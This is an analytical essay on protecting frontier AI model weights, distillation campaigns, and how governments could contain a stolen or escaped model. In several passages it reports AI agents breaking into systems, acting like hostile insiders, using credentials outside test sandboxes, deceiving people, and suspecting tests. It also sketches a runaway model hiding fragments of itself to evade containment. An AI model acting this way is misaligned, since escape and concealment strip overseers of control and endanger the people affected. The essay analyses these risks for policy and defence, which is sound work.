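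A developer can therefore slow a theft greatly by limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. RAND includes such limits at its fourth security level and wants hardware to enforce them, since an intruder who has taken over the software could switch off a limit set in software. Customers need not notice the limit, because a connection of 1 megabit a second can carry roughly 31,000 tokens of text every second if a token takes up about four bytes. A large service would need many such connections, though, and a thief who could use a hundred of them at once could again copy the weights in about 22 hours. The developer therefore has to limit the total across all connections and watch for unusual traffic within that limit.

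Slowing a theft helps only if the developer notices it in time. According to RAND, most advanced groups that break into networks go undiscovered for years, so a patient group could wait 93 days for a copy to finish. Anthropic took about seven months to find a break-in that its own model had committed in January 2026. A thief might also compress the weights, which shortens the transfer but loses some quality. However, a model that takes three months to copy may no longer be at the frontier by the time the copy is complete.

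Limits on outgoing data don't stop a thief who carries out a storage drive, or one who runs the model on the developer's own machines without copying it. Training methods may fit on a few pages, so they could be sent out without exceeding the limits. Distillation trains another model on the original's answers, which the limits have to let through. Altering a model requires sending data in, so limits on outgoing data don't prevent it.

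### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each level by the kind of attacker a system can probably stop. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

1. Level one should stop amateurs, including hobbyists and more experienced hackers who attack at random. It takes ordinary good practice, such as regular software updates and a second proof of identity at login.
2. Level two should stop most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target. The weights stay on servers and off employees' own devices, and outside specialists review the defences. This level does not cover insiders, who are among the biggest remaining risks for a developer that has reached it.
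3. Level three should stop criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. Staff can work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval, and an intruder who gets through one layer of defence meets another that works independently.
4. Level four should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than 100 such operations a year. The developer isolates the stored weights, limits outgoing data and bans personal devices near the equipment.
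5. Level five should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Even those states rarely mount an attack of this kind, in which dedicated teams design their methods around a single target.

The difference between levels four and five is mostly how much a state wants the model. An intelligence agency that treats a developer as one target among many will move on if the defences are good, but it may spend years trying to steal a model it believes could decide a war. A developer therefore needs better security as its models become more capable, even if its rivals' hackers do not improve.

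RAND offers the levels as guidance and warns that judging real systems against them is difficult and even controversial. No official body certifies that a company is at level three. When the attacker is a state, most of the analysis assumes that it is foreign and tries to take the weights in secret. Protecting the weights is much harder if the developer's own government's spies want them and are willing to use force at home.

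### Where the leading developers stand

The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or slightly below level three. ProtoThema takes this to mean that they can withstand conventional attacks but remain vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. A company slightly below level three would be less secure than that, because protection against criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees begins at that level.

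Two unnamed people gave the rating, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes a similar view from Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security. She said the two are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a slightly higher estimate, placing most frontier developers somewhere between finishing level two and firmly reaching level three, with perhaps a few starting on level four.

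The best evidence on how well leading models are protected comes from Anthropic's August risk report. According to Free Press Journal, the company acknowledged that its security could not counter sophisticated insiders or government hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the level of security required. Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses, but the claim that its competitors also fall short is convenient for it.

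Neither company disputed the rating in its reply to the Financial Times. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models is a national security matter that needs cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

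OpenAI's July 2026 incident is also relevant to the rating, because the company's agents behaved roughly as a hostile insider would. It shows that people at OpenAI could miss an attack from within for days. It does not prove that an insider could have stolen the weights, because the agents were not trying to take them.

No foreign state is publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a leading American model. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli news report, says the Financial Times offered no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models. Weights have leaked in other ways, and RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The models were a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral that leaked in early 2024.

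Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley and the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, has asked the companies directly. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that Khanna wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access their weights. He also asked what they were doing to prevent theft. Khanna thinks the theft of one advanced model could instantly wipe out the American lead. If the companies know about the attempts against them, their answers could settle more than another anonymous rating would.

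In September 2026 Khanna sent different questions to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, three of the leading Chinese developers. According to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks*, he asked about their plans for AGI and superintelligence, whether they could switch off a model that people had lost control of, and whether they would accept independent inspections. The companies had not answered his earlier request to join American developers in slowing down.

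Most of the known frontier Chinese models are fully open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, according to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*. China therefore has less to lose from the theft of weights, but its developers do seem to guard their methods and their people. DeepSeek reportedly makes employees surrender their passports, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

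### Copying by distillation

A company that cannot steal a model can still train its own model on the target's answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them. This copies only some of the target's abilities, because the company's model is trained on just the kinds of task the company asked about. The company also needs a reasonably capable model to start from.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, few enough to pass for a busy customer's usage, so a developer that looks at one account at a time could easily miss such a campaign.

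In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said that these firms had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They did not say that Beijing had ordered the campaigns.

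The firms used resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide where their requests came from, and switched routes automatically when an American company blocked one. According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into believing it was a MiniMax product. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that by mid-2026 Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning.

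Distillation is attractive because it is cheap. At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, a billion tokens cost $20,000, and the firms paid less by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies call distillation the core of the firms' development strategy rather than a supplement to it. This may overstate its role, because developers train a frontier model on trillions of tokens before they refine its skills, and a few billion could supply only a small part of the total. Those few billion could still matter a great deal in the refining stage, when good examples of reasoning or programming are scarce, and most of the uses that the agencies list belong to that stage.

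The advisory's timeline is also puzzling. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after the first versions of R1 and V3 came out. DeepSeek later updated both models, which may explain part of the mismatch.

The House Homeland Security Committee reached a similar conclusion to the agencies in November, finding in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help to supply the training data. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work at all. Distillation accounts for only part of that difference of about seven months, because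 Chinese developers also read published research, adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, and buy similar training data. If the estimate is right, ending distillation would therefore extend the American lead by less than seven months.

The Chinese side has answered few of these charges directly. DeepSeek had not commented on the accusation that it distilled OpenAI's models when The Decoder covered it, and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters about Khanna's letters. A reasonable defence is that the agencies themselves accept distillation as a legitimate and useful technique, and American developers use it on their own models. The agencies object to its use at this scale, in breach of the companies' terms and with elaborate efforts to avoid detection. It is open to argument whether that amounts to theft or to a serious breach of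 contract.

Developers cannot stop distillation completely while they sell access to their models, but they can make it less rewarding. The agencies recommend looking for accounts that run nonstop or reach their usage limits as soon as they are opened. A developer can then show suspected distillers less of the model's reasoning, or quietly send their requests to a weaker model. An honest customer flagged by mistake would also get worse answers without knowing why.

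### What stronger security costs

Rosen told the Financial Times that to go above security level three, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to isolate systems from outside networks, strengthen their control over suppliers and restrict employees' access to sensitive information. Each of these measures slows research. For example, an engineer who could once test an idea in an afternoon may have to wait for permission to use the right machine.

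By July 2025, according to The Decoder, OpenAI kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection, and employees could work only on projects for which they had clearance. Staff developing the o1 model could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. These restrictions reduced what any one spy could steal, but researchers could no longer ask whoever was most likely to know the answer.

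Protecting methods is more disruptive than protecting weights, because a developer can lock the weights in a few machines, but its staff discuss the methods in almost every technical conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that the two highest levels of protection for methods would require isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Many AI researchers come from abroad and are used to publishing their work, so a company that imposed these measures could lose some of the people whose ideas it wanted to protect. The RAND team writes that a developer might reasonably choose level four for its weights and only level two for its methods, if it judges that adversaries are more likely to target the weights. A rival could then still learn how to build the next model, even if it could not steal the current one.

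Anthropic is the best-documented case of a developer giving up time to improve security. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Amodei says the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. He denied that any incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic separately held back the general release of some new models while it improved its filters against misuse.

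The company also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its methods. It is replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write, so that it has fewer suppliers to trust. Dozens of technical employees, most of them from the teams that train and run the models, had already moved to security and safety work, and more than 100 others are now following.

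Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei, quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, says this number is typical of what AI now finds across the industry. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the issues were serious or how many remain, but it suggests that years of ordinary security work had missed many weaknesses in Anthropic's systems. An attacker with a comparable model could search for the same weaknesses, so a developer has to find them first.

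Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions the delay, pointing out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. In October, the company had also disclosed a postponement of more than a month to protect its weights, in the prospectus for its share offering. The blogger accepts that the schedule did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing commercial models throughout the autumn, and it alone decides when its security is good enough to resume.

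The case for a six-week delay depends on how much of a lead it protects. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead and each week of delay shortens it by a week, a six-week delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by at least about 23 percentage points when the lead is six months, or 12 points when it is a year. Those are large reductions for six weeks' work. The calculation underestimates the benefit of the delay in that restricted clusters will protect later models as well, but overestimates it in that a stolen model goes out of date and a thief might not be able to build on it. It also counts only the effect on the lead, and so omits other harms, such as what a criminal group could do with the weights.

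Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have not fully kept this promise, partly because they have intellectual property to hide. But every evaluator with wide access is another person a foreign intelligence service could bribe or deceive. Inside a company, strict separation between teams may mean that fewer employees see enough of a project to notice a problem.

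Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers describe their security publicly in general terms and give the details to a government agency on request. This would let outsiders check a company's defences without giving attackers a guide, though the agency would need staff who can judge what they read.

Companies lack access to classified intelligence about foreign hackers, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that a company could put all of the strongest security measures in place without government help. The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn level five into a standard that AI companies could adopt, according to multipliercg. Secure buildings, staff vetting and trustworthy supply chains can take years to arrange, so the RAND team advises developers that might eventually need them to start planning now.

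## What could be done after a model is stolen or escapes?

The response to a stolen or escaped model depends mainly on whether anyone controls the copy. If a rival state holds stolen weights, other governments can threaten it, bargain with it or try to stay ahead of it. If nobody controls the copy, there is nobody to bargain with, but governments can try to switch off the machines running it, and the rival state may want them off too. In both cases, somebody has to notice the problem, work out who or what is responsible, contain the damage and recover from it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out much the same sequence for runaway models.

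### Why nobody can recall the weights

A thief who returns a stolen model can keep another copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that even an honest promise to delete a model is hard to check, because training puts copies of the weights on many chips at once and developers save more copies as they go. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that wants governments to halt frontier AI development, and he calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If China agreed to delete a stolen American model, the United States would have little more than China's word that it had done so. An escaped model poses the same difficulty, since finding and deleting 50 copies does not show that no others exist.

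A model's file does no harm until the model is run. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so the harm depends on what the model can do and how fast its holder can put it to work. Suppose that searching a country's banking software for flaws would take one copy 1,000 days, that the work divides perfectly, and that each copy needs ten chips. A criminal group with 100 chips would finish in 100 days, giving the banks some time to react, while a state with 100,000 chips would finish in about two and a half hours. An escaped model would have to find its own chips, so it would start with a number closer to the criminal group's.

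### What harm is plausible now

Cyberattack is the most immediate danger. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete alone doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026, and two later models exceeded that trend. A new version of Anthropic's Mythos then completed all of AISI's simulated attacks, as reported in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. But AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and do not penalise an agent for setting off alarms. The results are therefore better evidence of the danger to a neglected hospital network than to a well-defended bank.

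Sceptics have argued that Anthropic exaggerates Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts their point that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks. If so, a thief gains less new ability than the headlines imply, but still gets the model without its filters or anyone watching its use. The models in AISI's July exercise, in which agents deceived real people, also ran without their providers' filters, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, so the exercise gives some idea of how a stolen copy might behave.

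A newer worry is that a stolen model could be used to find weaknesses in encryption. In December 2026 the NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption, after AI companies had privately reported previously unknown weaknesses in present systems. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* says that this discovery is separate from the theoretical results Anthropic published the same week, and that its importance is unclear. The NSA and two other agencies said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". But a state with a stolen copy of a model could find the same weakness as the company that built it, and use it rather than quietly report it. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that spies also collect encrypted data now in the hope of reading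 it later. Upgrading encryption would not protect the data they already have.

The evidence on biological weapons is less alarming. Anthropic had teams use Mythos 5.2 on a task involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished it in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged what was new or important. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees but doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. An escaped model would also need people or robots to do the laboratory work, whereas a state that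 stole the weights would already have them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried in September that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast, for a period that begins in March 2027, depends on agents becoming much more capable while remaining about as misaligned as those in July. The assumption about capability is reasonable, because at AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, models could handle hacking tasks about 2.4 times as long after six months and almost six times as long after 12.

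The second assumption looks weaker than it did in September. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, mostly on problems that they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That is a large improvement, but 3.1% is still worrying for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents. Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than those of earlier Claude models, so it may behave worse outside one. A damaging botnet on Amodei's timetable seems plausible, but it seems less likely that one could hold the whole internet against defenders who have similar models and far more chips.

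### Noticing

Any evidence of a theft is in the records of who opened the files and how much data left the network. A thief who sold access to the model might reveal the theft, because the developer could compare the copy's answers with the original's. An intelligence agency that used the model only in-house would avoid that risk. The first sign might then be that a rival's hackers had improved, which could have many other causes.

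An escaped model is harder to hide, because it uses chips that somebody pays for and has to communicate with other machines. Even so, in July Hugging Face noticed the attack a week before OpenAI realised that the agents were its own. In a RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little outside checking. Open-weight models are even harder to monitor, since anyone can modify and run them unobserved.

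Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. The scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* could help supply one. Signs of its fourth level include strategic concealment and measurable harm, and at the fifth level corrective measures no longer work. An emergency plan triggered only at level five would start too late. But the July attack arguably showed some of the level-four signs and ended within days, so a trigger at that level would sometimes involve the authorities in an incident that a company could handle.

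Reporting rules might shorten the delay. California, New York and the EU now require reports of AI incidents, but The Future Society, a policy institute, says no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a bill that would give developers seven days to report an incident to the Commerce Department, but the July agents broke deep into Hugging Face's systems within hours.

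### Working out who or what is responsible

If a Chinese model escaped human control and attacked American power stations, investigators might trace the attack to a model that Chinese engineers had trained, running in a Chinese data centre. They might find the same if Beijing had ordered the attack. Evidence that is equally likely under both explanations should not lead an analyst to favour either, however strong it looks. Intercepted orders, targets that suit a military plan, or similar damage inside China would be more useful evidence.

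Theft makes it even harder to tell who is responsible for an AI attack. If Chinese hackers attacked with a stolen copy of Claude, investigators who recognised the model might conclude that Anthropic had lost control of it. A government that had ordered an attack could also blame a runaway model, and its rivals would struggle to disprove the claim.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025, with current and former US officials among the players. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players had to advise the president without knowing who was behind it. If China was responsible, they wanted to mobilise in case it moved against Taiwan, but if a runaway AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread. They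 saw no way to do both. In the second half of the game, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled.

The players therefore looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible. They proposed hardening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing, and the United States has since announced one for AI incidents. Four games cannot predict what a real government would do, and the scenario assumed that the agents had already spread around the world. But the two responses would conflict in any serious attack of uncertain origin.

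### Stopping the copies

Almost nothing can contain stolen weights once a state has them. Other governments can make it harder for that state to get chips, which limits how many copies of the model it can run. Cutting the power to its data centres would mean attacking another state. The developer may have to retire the original model, because the thief can use the weights to find inputs that make the model misbehave, then use those inputs against the developer's customers.

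Authorities have more options with a runaway model. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene, from a system that works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading in a stock market crash, designed to disconnect the system if the breakers themselves fail. Against an adversarial system, authorities should escalate from isolating one machine to shutting down networks and finally power grids, keeping each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Circuit breakers would face little political resistance and could be set up now, but an automatic switch for a national grid would do enormous damage if a false alarm triggered it.

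Cutting power or network access at one data centre is among the milder steps. It works if the model is running nowhere else, but it also stops the work of every other customer there. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident too large for one data centre would probably involve a great many of them, so officials should not count on escalating slowly. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require frontier developers to keep the ability to throttle or shut down their models, but that would not stop copies running elsewhere.

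Governments would need cloud companies' help to find copies of the model. A developer could send the companies a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, along with the addresses and stolen passwords that the AI agents had used, and the companies could search for matches and suspend the accounts. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so a small number of companies could search much of it. But the fingerprint would not match if the model had compressed or altered its weights, and a thorough search would mean inspecting what innocent customers run. Some hosts would refuse to help or be out of reach. The Future Society says that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are.

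An incomplete search may only delay the model's spread. If a search removed 950 of 1,000 copies and the remaining 50 doubled every month, there would be 1,000 again in a little over four months.

### Measures with global reach

Another RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), considered what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a runaway model had already spread worldwide and threatened human survival or the government.

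One option is to explode nuclear warheads at high altitude so the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the pulse's field strength inside tenfold, and many data centres may have comparable protection. The pulse could instead cripple the power grids that people need to survive, and the explosions would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers. Vermeer thinks the conditions for using this option are extremely unlikely to all be met. If the authorities know where the model is running, he would rather they cut the power there.

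Shutting down the internet is less destructive, but probably impossible to do completely. The most practical target is the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, which relies on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them American. If all 13 servers stopped, most lookups would fail only after about a day, because other computers keep temporary copies of the records. Even then, a capable model could use the numerical addresses directly. Disconnecting the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private networks would still carry some. A shutdown would also affect finance, public safety and industrial control systems, which all depend on the internet, and officials would have to search for the model without it.

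Vermeer's last option is to use other AI systems against the escaped one. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the escaped AI needs. Another would search for copies of the escaped AI and delete them. This second kind could run on whole data centres while the escaped AI had to use whatever chips it could find. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options. However, they do not yet exist, and the second kind might itself escape control if it were given enough freedom to succeed.

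Vermeer concludes that existing tools may offer no effective solution, so prevention and planning with other countries matter more. His study covers only measures that one country could take quickly, so it leaves out most cooperative ones. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed the paper before publication, is more hopeful that preparation could help. For example, power companies could install shutdown controls that only a person on site can operate, and governments could protect food and medicine supplies so that fewer people would die in a shutdown. Leaders who expected the harm to be manageable would be more willing to order a shutdown.

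### Repairing weaknesses in advance

Fixing software before an attack helps whether a model is stolen or escapes, and it does not require knowing who the attacker is. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched an effort worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has searched its code for bugs with successive Claude models, and one of its engineers told Anthropic that each round left fewer and subtler ones.

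Searching their own code with the same model should protect defenders especially well against a stolen copy, which will tend to find the bugs they have already found and miss the rest. The protection weakens against a newer model. The same Mozilla engineer said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding vulnerabilities, and a security firm reported that no other frontier model it tested had found one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Defenders therefore have to repeat the search with each new model, preferably before anyone can steal it.

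After a flaw is found, somebody still has to write a fix and every user has to install it. The NSA advises agencies to isolate and monitor systems they cannot fix at once. Old equipment in factories and water plants may remain unfixed for years.

### Recovering

After a theft, the developer and its government recover mainly by making the copy obsolete. They repair the flaws that the model can find, replace passwords and train a better model. In AISI's tests in 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier, and the institute has since found narrower gaps. If that continues, much of the hacking ability a thief gains will be free to download within months, although AISI cautions that open models may not match the latest jumps as quickly. A state could still use those months to plant hidden access in foreign networks, and that access would remain useful long after the model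 was out of date.

Recovery has to wait until the runaway model is gone. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment too early would mean starting the response over. A model that predicted a shutdown might hide pieces of its weights on thousands of home computers, with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the model once the authorities ease containment. The reassembled model would run slowly, but it would have information about why its first attempt failed. Nobody has seen a model do this, and the pieces would be useless if too many of the computers had been wiped or thrown away.

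The safest remedy is to replace the affected computers and networks, but few governments would pay for this unless the damage were catastrophic. A cheaper one is to restart systems in a restricted mode and check them before reconnecting them. RAND's players wanted backups of critical systems in finance, food and health care, and a communication channel that the AI could not have compromised. The backups would be just as useful after an attack by a state. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

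### Does governments' ability to restrain AI shrink with time?

Barnett argues that by the time governments decide to restrain frontier AI, they may no longer be able to. He considers an international agreement that would ban training above a set amount of computing power and keep AI chips in monitored data centres. He lists 15 developments that could undermine it, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the creation of a dangerous model. He rates six as difficult to reverse and the other four, such as states refusing inspections, as reversible.

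Better training methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by an estimated threefold to sixtyfold a year. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today and that inspectors can reliably find any cluster of more than 100. A cluster small enough to stay hidden could train the same model after a little over four years of progress at the slow rate, or about 13 months at the fast rate. The gap between open and closed models in AISI's tests is also narrowing, which suggests that dangerous abilities become harder to contain over time.

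But governments' ability to restrain AI depends on politics as well as technology, and political support can grow. Barnett accepts that world leaders are unlikely to allow intrusive inspections today but thinks they might if they feared a catastrophe, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. Tools for monitoring chips should also improve. Very few factories make these chips, and Barnett does not expect that to change soon.

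Another problem is that existing systems may already meet his definition of a dangerous model, which includes any model that can substantially help to build a catastrophic one. He assumes that none do, but METR's estimate of how much AI now speeds up Anthropic's development makes that doubtful. If they do, one of the five nearly irreversible developments has already happened, and governments would have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them. That would be much harder, but not necessarily hopeless as long as running many copies still takes a data centre.

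Barnett admits nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. He sees this as a reason to act early, but it also means a government cannot tell whether an expensive measure is urgent or too late. His cheaper proposals are easier to defend. For instance, if new chips had to report their location, officials could search for an escaped model more quickly and estimate how many copies of a stolen model a rival could run, even if they never restricted training.

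## What is the case for putting being first ahead of control and security?

Someone can take the risks of theft and loss of control seriously and still want the United States to put being first ahead of both. The usual reason is that losing to China would be worse. The argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI will bring a decisive military or economic advantage.
2. An early lead will last or grow.
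3. A rival will not stop if the leader does.
4. A rival's victory would be worse than the added risk of haste.
5. A leader can spend part of its lead on safety.

The premise about using up the lead implies that only the country in front has time to be careful, so this is an argument about caution as well as speed.

### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defended all five premises in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wants an alliance of democracies to reach superintelligence first, use some of its lead to make the technology safe, and then enforce safety rules on the rest of the world.

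Later that year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional commission, called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Its recommendation, as Rendall and colleagues quote it, covers "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The idea of slowing down at the dangerous moment comes from Aschenbrenner, not the commission.

President Trump's argument does not include spending the lead. In September 2026, he opposed calls for a slowdown because he said the country must not lose its lead, according to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*. He has also argued for lighter rules by citing the risk of China catching up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning concerns the fourth premise. Amodei, who agrees with him, describes it as the view that a Chinese lead would gravely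 endanger the United States and the world.

Anthropic accepts most of the premises but wants to go more slowly. Its *2028* (May 2026) argued that democracies must lead and that the right policies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. By the autumn its chief executive, Amodei, was also calling for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. His September essay sets a limit on slowing down, which Trump's version lacks and a pause would exceed. According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

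### Would the winner gain a decisive advantage?

Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

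His figure of a century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal speed, so the present lead of six or seven months would be worth five or six years of ordinary progress. That is useful, but far smaller than the coalition's lead. Aschenbrenner replies that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. He may be right, but the case for racing then depends on an explosion that AI researchers still disagree about.

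China also has nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome them. He argues that better sensors could find the quietest submarines, millions of tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. James Fearon disputes this in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that a state could cancel out nuclear deterrence only with a first strike that destroys all of the other side's weapons or a nearly perfect defence, and he thinks AI is unlikely to provide either.

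A first strike succeeds only if almost everything works. Suppose a state has 200 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker destroys all 200 only about 13% of the time. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99.9%, the overall figure rises to about 82%, which still leaves an 18% chance of retaliation. A real attacker would not know these percentages, because nobody can rehearse such an attack. The defender can also make the attack harder with cheap decoys.

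A cyberattack could avoid this arithmetic by disabling the whole arsenal at once. Fearon answers that states can disconnect their nuclear systems from outside networks much more thoroughly than they do now. He adds that the effects of an attack on communications would wear off, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then.

Defence is harder still. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, 99% of which the defenders reportedly intercepted. The same success rate against 300 nuclear missiles would let three through. Even if a missile shield were perfect, a rival could smuggle small bombs into the country or leave them on the seabed near its ports. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

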